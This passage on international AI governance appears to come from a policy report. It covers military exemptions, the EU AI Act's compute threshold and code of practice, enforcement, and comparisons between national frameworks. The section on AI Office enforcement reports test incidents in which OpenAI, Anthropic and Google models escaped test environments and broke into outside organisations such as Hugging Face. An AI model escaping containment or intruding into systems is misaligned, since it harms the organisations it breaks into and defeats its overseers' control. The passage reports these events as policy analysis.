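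The voting rule explains much of this result. Russia lost most of its arguments over content at UNESCO, where no government had a veto, but at the CCW it could remove a verb that most of the other parties wanted.

### Going around a veto

Farge reported that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the CCW. The landmine ban is a good precedent. In 1996 the CCW's parties could agree only on tighter restrictions on landmines, so a group of states negotiated a complete ban elsewhere, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. Most countries have since joined, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

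A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be much stronger than anything the CCW will adopt. It would bind the states that joined and might discourage others from using such weapons openly. But it would not reassure a country whose main rival stayed out. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined it.

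Autonomous weapons would also be harder to check than mines. An inspector can find a mine in a warehouse, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for a person to approve each attack, and a later update could change that. Members would need to give each other access to software or records that armies normally keep secret.

### Whether the exemptions were worth it

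Defenders of the exemptions can argue, with fairly strong evidence, that governments could not have agreed on civilian rules without them. The EU's member states insisted on a wider exemption than the Commission had proposed, and the weapons talks show how a few military powers can delay a text under a consensus rule. If the AI Act's drafters had insisted on covering armies, Europeans would probably have no rules on hiring or lending software.

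The exemptions may not have needed to be so wide. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Ukraine were among the countries that endorsed principles on testing and oversight at A Coruña, which shows that some serious military powers will accept such principles, at least voluntarily. Exempting military use was also not enough to make the civilian convention popular, since it has few ratifications.

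Opponents of the exemptions argue that they removed the uses where states most need assurance about each other. Excluding military use takes almost nothing away from a text on fair lending, but it could deprive an agreement on frontier AI of most of its value.

Suppose two rival states agree that developers must test every new frontier model for six months before release, with an exemption for military use. A developer in one of them finishes a model in January. The public has to wait until July, but the defence ministry can start using the model at once. The other state assumes that its rival's army is six months ahead of the civilian market. It therefore has a strong reason to give its own army early access, and perhaps to give its developers military contracts so that they can skip the tests. The exemption then also undermines the civilian rule, because both apply to the same models.

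A better exemption for a safety agreement would cover how armies use a model, but not the model itself. Developers would have to run the same tests on every frontier model, whoever the customer was, but armies could keep secret how they later used the models. Defence ministries might accept this more easily than limits on weapons, since they also want to know whether a model is reliable before they depend on it. They would still worry that test results could reveal their capabilities, so governments would have to agree on who could see the results.

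Nuclear inspections offer a model for the remaining cases. States without nuclear weapons sign a standard agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency that lets them withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military purpose, such as submarine fuel. A state that does this must tell the agency, confirm that it will not use the material for weapons, and keep the agency informed of the total amount and composition. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. An AI agreement could likewise require a government to report how many frontier models it had exempted from testing, without having to describe what they do. If that number rose sharply after the agreement took effect, the other parties would have reason to suspect that developers were using the exemption to avoid the tests.

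## Passing binding rules that reach foreign companies: the EU AI Act

A government can write rules for foreign companies that want to sell in its market, even if it cannot get other states to agree. The EU did this with the AI Act, which binds American and Chinese developers although neither the US nor China had a vote on it. Russia and the United States could weaken the mandate for a weapons treaty, but they had no veto over the AI Act, and no state has to ratify it. However, a developer can avoid the rules by staying out of the market, and foreign governments have little reason to help enforce them.

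### From guidelines to a regulation

The AI Act grew out of a voluntary text. In 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society. In April 2019 they published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, with seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Companies could check themselves against a list of questions, but there was no penalty for not doing so.

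Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the members had drafted "red lines", including one on social scoring, then dropped the term under pressure from industry. Two years later the Commission proposed a law banning social scoring by public authorities, and the final Act extended the ban to companies. The Council of Europe's convention only asks states to consider bans. The EU could go further partly because a regulation needs only a qualified majority of member states and a majority in the European Parliament, so one or two reluctant governments cannot block it.

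The Commission's April 2021 proposal turned most of the seven requirements into duties, such as keeping records and letting a person intervene, for high-risk systems. The requirement on environmental and social well-being stayed mostly voluntary. An inspector can check whether a company kept its records far more easily than whether its software was good for society.

The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models because it classified software by its intended use, and a chatbot has no single use. The member states added some provisions on general-purpose AI to their negotiating position in December 2022, a week after the release of ChatGPT, and Parliament proposed stronger ones in June 2023. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to have the most capable models governed by codes of conduct instead of the law. The negotiators agreed in December that the law would set general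 duties and a code of practice would supply the details. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### The four levels of risk

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives most of the examples below.

| Level | Examples | Main rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work, "nudification" apps | Ban | February 2025; December 2026 for nudification apps |
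| High | Software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides on credit; AI in robot surgery | Risk management, suitable data, records, human oversight and an assessment before sale | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, and label its output | August 2026, with a grace period for some older systems |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No new duties | – |

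Regulating AI by its use works fairly well for responsible AI, because the harm depends on the use. A mistake in ranking songs does little harm, but the same technique used in hiring can unfairly deny someone a job. Regulating by use works badly for AI safety, because the same model may write poems for one user and help another attack a power station. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

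### The compute threshold

The Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, test how the models respond to attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

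The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. A common estimate of the total is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words that the model reads. The 6 comes from the roughly two operations per parameter that the model needs to make a prediction for each token, plus about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

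A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens stays below the threshold:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

With 20 trillion tokens it is above:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

The model crosses the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it, and then takes on all the duties for models with systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it is unusually capable or has many business users. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

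The Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations is a rough measure of danger, because better methods get more ability out of the same amount of compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, yet V3 rivalled leading models when it came out in December 2024. Developers can also get more ability from a given amount of training compute by training a small model on a large one's answers, or by letting a finished model spend longer on each problem. A specialised biology model might be dangerous with far less compute, and the threshold doesn't account for a model's safeguards.

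Even so, compute has a practical advantage over any direct measure of danger, because a developer can estimate compute before training starts but has to test a model to find out what it can do. The threshold is a defensible way to decide which models to test first, though it would be a poor way to decide which are safe. A safety agreement that used a compute threshold would need a quick procedure for changing it. The Commission can adjust the EU's threshold without a new law, although Parliament and the member states can object.

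### The code of practice

The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but leaves the methods to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

A developer that signs the safety chapter promises to write a framework for managing risks, including attacks with biological or other mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It must set in advance the level of risk it will accept, test its models against that level, and send the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.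 These duties are far more precise than any in the Council of Europe convention.

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The current list, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, complaining that the code restricted innovation, and none of the large Chinese developers is on the list.

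Companies that did not sign the code of practice still have to obey the Act, but must show their compliance in another way. Signing should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies therefore have a selfish reason to sign, which they rarely have with a declaration. It is worth copying the way legislators impose a general duty, which is hard to change, while experts write the detailed methods, which they can revise as the technology changes.

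### How the law reaches abroad

The Act covers any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. Cooley notes that it also applies where people in the EU use a system's output. A recruitment agency in Singapore that ranks applicants for an employer in Lyon can be covered even if its software runs only in Singapore. Most foreign developers of general-purpose models must also appoint a representative in the EU whom the regulator can contact.

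The AI Office's powers over these developers began on 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and require changes. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases the Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If releasing a model before finishing the tests would earn it an extra €150 million, the maximum fine deters it only if it thinks the chance of having to pay is more than one in four. The likelihood of detection therefore matters as much as the percentage in the law.

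The Commission began enforcement with a fairly small staff. Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the office's evaluation unit. The staff can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which the Commission appointed in June 2026.

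The threat of losing market access also gives the EU little leverage over a developer that earns nothing in Europe. If such a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, a recall will not remove the copies already on people's computers.

### The 2026 amendment

The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them.

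- High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.
- AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.
- A new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, applies from 2 December 2026.

The 2030 deadline for systems meant for public authorities was already in the 2024 Act, though some lawyers' summaries also list it as a delay.

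The official reason was that too much of what the Act depended on was not ready. The Act sets broad requirements, such as suitable accuracy, and relies on technical standards to explain how companies can meet them. The standards bodies had to agree on methods in a field that had few settled ones, and they began while legislators were still changing the text. Many governments were also late. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news service, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for enforcement by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

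MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, at first opposed a delay. But in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission proposed the delay that November. Supporters argued that companies should not have to meet a requirement before anyone can tell them what compliance involves. This is reasonable, although the law lets companies prove compliance without the standards.

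More than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions attacked the wider package of digital changes as a rollback of people's rights. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that the aim was to help companies "without reducing the level of protection". Someone whom a faulty hiring system rejects in early 2027 would find that hard to accept. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that a system already on sale before the new date falls under the high-risk rules only if its maker later changes it substantially. Companies therefore have a reason to launch systems in November 2027 and then change them as little as possible. A rush of launches that autumn would show that the delay had weakened protection for longer than 16 months.

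The amendment was only partly a retreat. Parliament added the new ban to the Commission's proposal, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). The AI Office became the sole supervisor of most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, so one regulator oversees both a chatbot and its model. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems in high-risk fields that they judge harmless, but legislators kept the requirement, which lets outsiders see how often companies exempt their own systems.

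The amendment left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, which is the most important fact about it for AI safety. Legislators postponed rules that affect thousands of employers, banks and hospitals, but not these duties, which affect a few dozen developers. A future agreement limited to frontier AI might meet less resistance because it would also affect few companies.

### What the AI Office has enforced

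In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes the AI Office's "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool. It keeps its formal powers for cases in which these dialogues are not enough.

According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, including additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

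The harder cases began with two accidents in the summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had broken into three outside organisations during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar incident, reported by Google in September, in which a Gemini model got into the systems of three companies.

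OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). It followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not found either company in breach or fined anyone.

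The Commission may not have the power to act on these incidents, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, thinks this exemption clearly covers what happened. An unnamed Commission official disagreed, according to a summary by the Taiwanese portal Yam News. The official said the Commission would not police the testing itself, but the Act could apply once a model had escaped and affected the EU market, where Hugging Face has customers. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might also count as a failure to assess risks.

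The Act's wording somewhat supports the Commission, because the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". But the drafters were thinking of planned trials outside the laboratory, and an escape does not fit that description well. The dispute could take years to reach a court. Lawmakers could avoid such disputes by making a developer's duties start when it begins to train or test a frontier model, rather than when it begins to sell one.

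An open letter to EU leaders complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had already raised the possibility of recalling models, telling reporters in September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If the AI Office is still sending questionnaires at the end of 2027 and has never tested a model against its developer's claims, companies will reasonably not take the threat of a recall seriously.

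### Testing the Brussels effect

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules abroad. The rules can spread when companies find it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere than to make separate products, or when other governments adopt similar laws. In 2022 the researchers Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted that parts of the AI Act would spread in both ways. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution expected a more limited effect, since companies could adapt much of their software to each market.

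When a foreign law resembles the AI Act, its drafters may have copied the Act, or they may have arrived at something similar because they had the same problem and had read the same OECD texts. Shared details that few people would think of independently are better evidence of copying than a shared general idea, such as stricter rules for riskier uses. The dates of earlier domestic bills also help show whether the drafters copied the Act.

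| Country | What happened | Similar to the AI Act | Different | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Law passed in December 2024, in effect since January 2026 | Extra duties for "high-impact" uses, compute threshold, local representatives for large foreign companies | No list of bans; threshold of 10^26; fines of at most 30 million won, about $20,000 | Parallel invention, with some copying |
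| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in December 2024 | Risk levels, bans, fines linked to revenue | More rights for individuals; payment for works used in training | Copying, with local additions |
| Vietnam | Law passed in December 2025, in effect since March 2026 | Risk levels, checks on high-risk systems | Three levels; more support for industry | Mostly copying |
| Canada | Bill introduced in June 2022, lapsed in January 2025 | Duties for "high-impact" systems | Left most details to later regulations | Retreat |

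South Korea's law is weaker evidence of the Brussels effect than is often claimed. Korean legislators had been introducing AI bills since 2020, before the Commission published its proposal, and the country had required large foreign internet companies to name a local representative since 2019. The law's compute threshold does seem to be borrowed, but possibly from the United States, where President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same figure of 10^26.

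Brazil is a better example of copying. In 2021 its lower house passed a short bill made up mostly of principles. A commission of jurists then studied foreign laws and proposed a draft much closer to the EU's, and the Senate based its version on that draft. Vietnam's law also follows the European pattern, and its drafters had both the EU and Korean texts to work from.

Canada's bill failed partly by accident, because it lapsed when Parliament's session ended. The minister responsible for it had proposed amendments in 2023 to bring it closer to the EU's law. But Evan Solomon, the AI minister in the next government, declined to bring it back unchanged and promised lighter regulation. The EU has also retreated, by delaying its own rules. As a result, the Korean and Vietnamese laws took effect in early 2026, although with grace periods, before most of the EU high-risk rules they resemble, which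 won't apply until December 2027.

The evidence from companies is also mixed. The best argument for a Brussels effect in AI safety is that developers usually train one frontier model for the whole world, so tests they run to comply with EU rules also benefit users in Texas or Kenya. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published their own safety frameworks by May 2024, more than a year before the code of practice, so much of what they promised in the code was probably not new to them.

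Companies can also choose not to offer their models in the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld from EU users the versions of Llama that could process images, blaming the unpredictability of European regulation. Its main worry seems to have been data protection rather than the AI Act, but the case shows that a developer can exclude EU users with a clause in a licence.

EU leaders do not seem to be counting on the Act to spread by itself. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that they renewed their push for a global agreement on AI in November 2026, with Virkkunen pointing out that incidents like the Hugging Face hack often cross borders.

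The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may eventually provide better evidence than any foreign statute. If the Commission gets either company to isolate its models more securely during tests, organisations everywhere, including those in countries with no AI law, will be safer. But the companies already had strong reasons to do this after the embarrassing accidents.

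## Fitting national frameworks together: guides, comparison tables and standards

With the AI Act, the EU wrote one law and left foreign companies and governments to adjust to it. Countries can also cooperate while keeping their own frameworks. Officials work out where the frameworks overlap so that a company can use the same work to satisfy several of them. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, call this regulatory interoperability, meaning intentional overlap and consistency between rules.

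Comparing texts appeals mainly because two agencies can do it without a treaty or a vote in parliament. Their work can also survive a change of government. The US standards agency, NIST, wrote its guidance on generative AI under an order from President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Four months later, NIST still published a table comparing that guidance with Singapore's.

Officials can only connect duties that their countries already have. If neither country requires developers to test their models, making the two frameworks compatible will not lead to any testing. Comparing texts also will not reassure rivals in a race, because it does not show whether either country enforces its rules.

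### What the national models ask, and of whom

Canada began with rules that bind federal departments and not companies. In March 2019, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat announced its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians*. The directive covers decisions about the public, such as employment insurance claims and passport renewals. It requires a department to complete an impact assessment and publish the results before it puts a system into use.

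According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the answers place the system at one of four impact levels. The software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

Suppose a system for benefit claims scores 58 percent of the possible risk points, which puts it at level III. If the department also earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15 percent from the risk score. This lowers the score to about 49 percent, which is level II, where the software may decide claims without a person. The department answers the questions itself, so it has some reason to rate its own safeguards generously. Publication is one check on this, and central approval is another. The Government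 of Canada's draft guide *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?* requires central approval from level II upwards.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* credits the directive with influencing public bodies in other jurisdictions. The Secretariat is not a neutral judge of its own directive, but the claim is plausible because other governments make similar decisions about benefits and permits and can freely reuse the directive's questionnaire.

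Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, also from 2019, is voluntary guidance for companies that use AI. It recommends that they assign responsibility for AI internally, manage their data and models, communicate with customers, and decide how closely people should supervise each system based on how likely and how severe the harm could be. The 2024 ASEAN guide follows the same structure, so this is one of the clearer cases of a national framework becoming a regional one.

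In 2022 Singapore added a testing toolkit, AI Verify. Its checklist, the *AI Verify Testing Framework*, covers 11 principles. Each item gives a desired outcome, a process for achieving it and the evidence a company should keep, and the company ticks "Yes", "No" or "N/A". Software tools run some of the tests.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 is voluntary too, and any organisation can use it. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (identify the risks of a particular use), measure (test for them) and manage (decide what to do about them). *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), NIST's supplement on generative AI, describes 12 risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons, and suggests about 200 actions. NIST deliberately left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

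Japan published voluntary guidelines in 2024 for businesses that develop, provide or use AI, and passed a law in 2025. The law sets up an AI headquarters under the prime minister and lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give advice. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy. Unlike South Korea's law, Japan's has no fines, so companies may find it hard to distinguish from the guidelines.

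### Three American states

Without a general federal law, some states have written their own rules for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers.

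New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

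California's and New York's laws fit together fairly well, largely because New York's governor had the RAISE Act rewritten to follow California's law more closely. A developer that discovers an incident at noon on 1 March 2027 would have until noon on 4 March to tell New York and until 16 March to tell California. If one report contained what both states ask for, the developer could send it to both by the New York deadline. Differences in strictness are fairly easy to handle, because a company can follow the stricter rule everywhere. Conflicts are much harder. If one state required developers to publish a test result that another required them to keep secret, no single practice would satisfy both.

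California also lets its emergency services office designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute for the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer could then meet California's reporting duty by complying with the federal rule. The clause doesn't cover foreign rules, but it deserves copying, and an international agreement could include a similar one.

### Following one requirement through a comparison table

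NIST calls its comparison tables "crosswalks". It published the first one with Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, in October 2023. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes this crosswalk as a guide to how adopting one framework can help meet the criteria of the other. According to ZDNET's *Singapore and US sync up on AI governance*, the aim was to reduce the cost of meeting several sets of requirements.

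The first table, NIST (2023), was too broad to be of much practical use. It matched a single American category, on having risk policies, with items under nine of Singapore's headings. The second, NIST (2025), is much more precise. It pairs individual actions from the American supplement with individual items in Singapore's checklist, but it gives only their code numbers, so a company has to look up both texts and judge for itself how well they match.

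The pairs below all concern what a developer does before release. Red-teaming means having people attack a system to find out how it fails.

| US suggested action | Singapore item paired with it | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk | Document a risk assessment, including a plan to halt | Almost the same |
| Share test results with those who approve the release | Run benchmarks and red-teaming, in particular before release, and share the results where applicable | Close |
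| Set minimum thresholds for a "go/no-go" decision on release | Document risks and safeguards for a review before release; manage the risks of model updates | Partial: neither Singapore item asks for a threshold |
| Before developing a highly capable model, plan tests for dangerous weapons and cyber capabilities | Monitor risks, including an assessment of such misuse before deployment | Partial: Singapore's check can come later |

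Under the third pair, a company in Singapore could test its new chatbot, document the risks, hold a review and tick "Yes" on both items without deciding in advance which score would stop the release. It would not have done what NIST suggests, although the table pairs the two. Another item in Singapore's checklist has the relevant staff decide whether the scores are acceptable, and IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* gives guidance on what counts as good enough. But the table doesn't list either of these next to the American threshold, so a company relying on the table alone would not find them there.

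The fourth pair is more important for AI safety. A developer that plans its tests before training can decide then what would make it stop. If it waits to check the finished model, it has already paid for training and, if the model is dangerous, has to protect the model file.

Even a perfect match would leave a legal gap, because neither government has agreed to accept evidence prepared for the other. This matters little now, since both frameworks are voluntary and most requests for evidence come from customers. But if the United States began to require tests of frontier models, a developer could not submit its AI Verify checklist and expect approval. American officials would want to know who ran the tests and whether anyone independent had checked the answers.

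Regulators have solved this problem for medicines. In 2017 the EU and the United States agreed to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. The American regulator first assessed the inspectorate of every EU country, and finished in July 2019. This took more than two years, even though the authorities had been inspecting factories for decades, and AI regulators have far less experience. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists a growing number of comparison tables, some of which outside organisations prepared. If the list keeps growing and no authority accepts another's test report, the tables have become a substitute for cooperation.

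### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Comparing frameworks two at a time soon becomes a lot of work as the number of countries grows. Ten countries would need 45 tables to cover every pair, but only ten if each compared its framework with one common standard.

The leading candidate for a common standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. Their members are national standards bodies, which have one vote each and send experts to a joint committee on AI. Many of these experts work for companies. The standard describes a management system, a set of policies and routines for running an organisation. NIST has compared the standard's clauses with the American framework, including those on assessing risks, treating them and assessing a system's impact.

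A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, ideally one that a national accreditation authority has approved, because ISO does not issue certificates itself. The auditors first read the company's documents, then interview staff and inspect records to see whether people follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits every year. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, and can leave out some of the standard's controls if it gives a reason.

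The auditors therefore check that a company has and follows a procedure for testing its models, but they do not test the models themselves. A company could set a high tolerance for risk, follow its own rules and release a dangerous model without losing its certificate. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and in 2026 it disclosed that Claude had broken into three outside organisations during tests. The disclosure does not show that the auditors did their job badly, because their job did not include finding out what Claude could do.

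### Why the European standards ran late

The EU needed standards with more legal weight. When the Commission approves a European standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity": regulators assume it complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. In 2023, the Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act. They were supposed to finish by August 2025.

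The committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act could not simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001. That standard helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes a committee of hundreds of experts from 35 countries, larger than anything people in the field had seen, with heated disputes over working methods and who could take part. Its size made the process more inclusive but also slower, because the committee works by consensus. Smith points out that such delays are common in EU law. The revision of a standard for cement, which he considers an easier subject than AI, has taken more than ten years.

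In October 2025 the two bodies decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation went well, and to leave the comments from that consultation for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measure as exceptional and temporary. It saves time, but companies may end up using a standard with mistakes that reviewers have already found.

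The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026, with legal effect from 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers only the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have and, like ISO/IEC 42001, mainly concerns the organisation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore somewhat overstates its importance in claiming that "This standard changes everything". Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are to follow, and legislators had already postponed the high-risk duties when EN 18286 appeared. If a law depends on unwritten standards, its duties should probably start a fixed time after the standards are ready. The Commission proposed something similar in 2025, but legislators preferred fixed dates.

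The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions, that a few large companies dominate the writing of these standards. The European Commission replied that standard-setting is a "private, independently operating activity" and that it could reject a finished standard but not dictate its technical content. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers without a vote. The group had earlier asked which organisations the experts worked for, and the Commission answered that it held no documents showing this. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness on 27 November. The complaint is serious because a company that helps write a standard also helps decide what regulators will presume to be legal.

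### How far the rules differ, and what it costs

Comparisons of national frameworks tend to show that they have a lot in common. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law compared several, including ISO/IEC 42001, AI Verify and the NIST framework, and found "significant commonalities" but varying levels of detail. The US–Singapore table shows a similar pattern. Both countries want companies to document risks and test before release, and their texts differ when one sets a threshold or a date.

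Faveri and colleagues worry more about the number of rules. They cite collections of more than 200 American AI laws and regulations and more than 1,400 AI-related standards, and argue that companies do not know which to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. Google's charitable arm paid for the report. Google would benefit from simpler rules, but a small company with no legal department would benefit more.

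There are few good measurements of what the differences cost. A 2018 survey by the International Federation of Accountants and the business group Business at OECD estimated that divergent rules cost financial companies 5 to 10 percent of turnover. The estimate came from the companies' own compliance staff, and finance has much older and denser rules than AI. For AI, a 2021 study for the European Commission led by Andrea Renda estimated that setting up a new quality management system would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000. This is the cost of complying with a rule, and differences between rules add to it only to the extent that a company has to repeat the work.

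Suppose a company spends €250,000 on a system for the EU and then enters a second country with similar requirements. The second system costs €50,000 if 80 percent of the work carries over, but another €250,000 if the regulator there refuses foreign evidence and the company has to start again. Recognising the EU evidence would therefore save €200,000, which could decide whether a start-up with 20 employees sells abroad. For a developer large enough to fall under the New York law, that saving is less than a tenth of a percent of annual revenue. Frontier developers have more to gain in time and security, because every government that insists on its own tests delays the release and needs access to a model that the company is trying to keep secret.

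## Getting promises from AI companies and checking them

A comparison table can only connect duties that already exist, and in early 2023 hardly any government had a law for frontier developers. The EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and the US Congress had passed nothing comparable. So several governments asked the companies for promises.

Seeking promises from AI companies had practical advantages. So few companies could build the most capable models that a government could invite nearly all of them to one meeting, and they knew far more than officials did about what their models could do. A promise also needs no vote in parliament and can cover what a company does in every country at once. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add that companies can try different ways of keeping a promise, and that the same promise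 can apply in countries with quite different legal systems.

The drawbacks come from the lack of penalties. A company can refuse to take part, do only part of what it promised, or claim to have complied when nobody can check. Wang and colleagues also worry that a public promise gives the impression of change when the company is doing what it did before.

### Three sets of promises

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, research risks to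 society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

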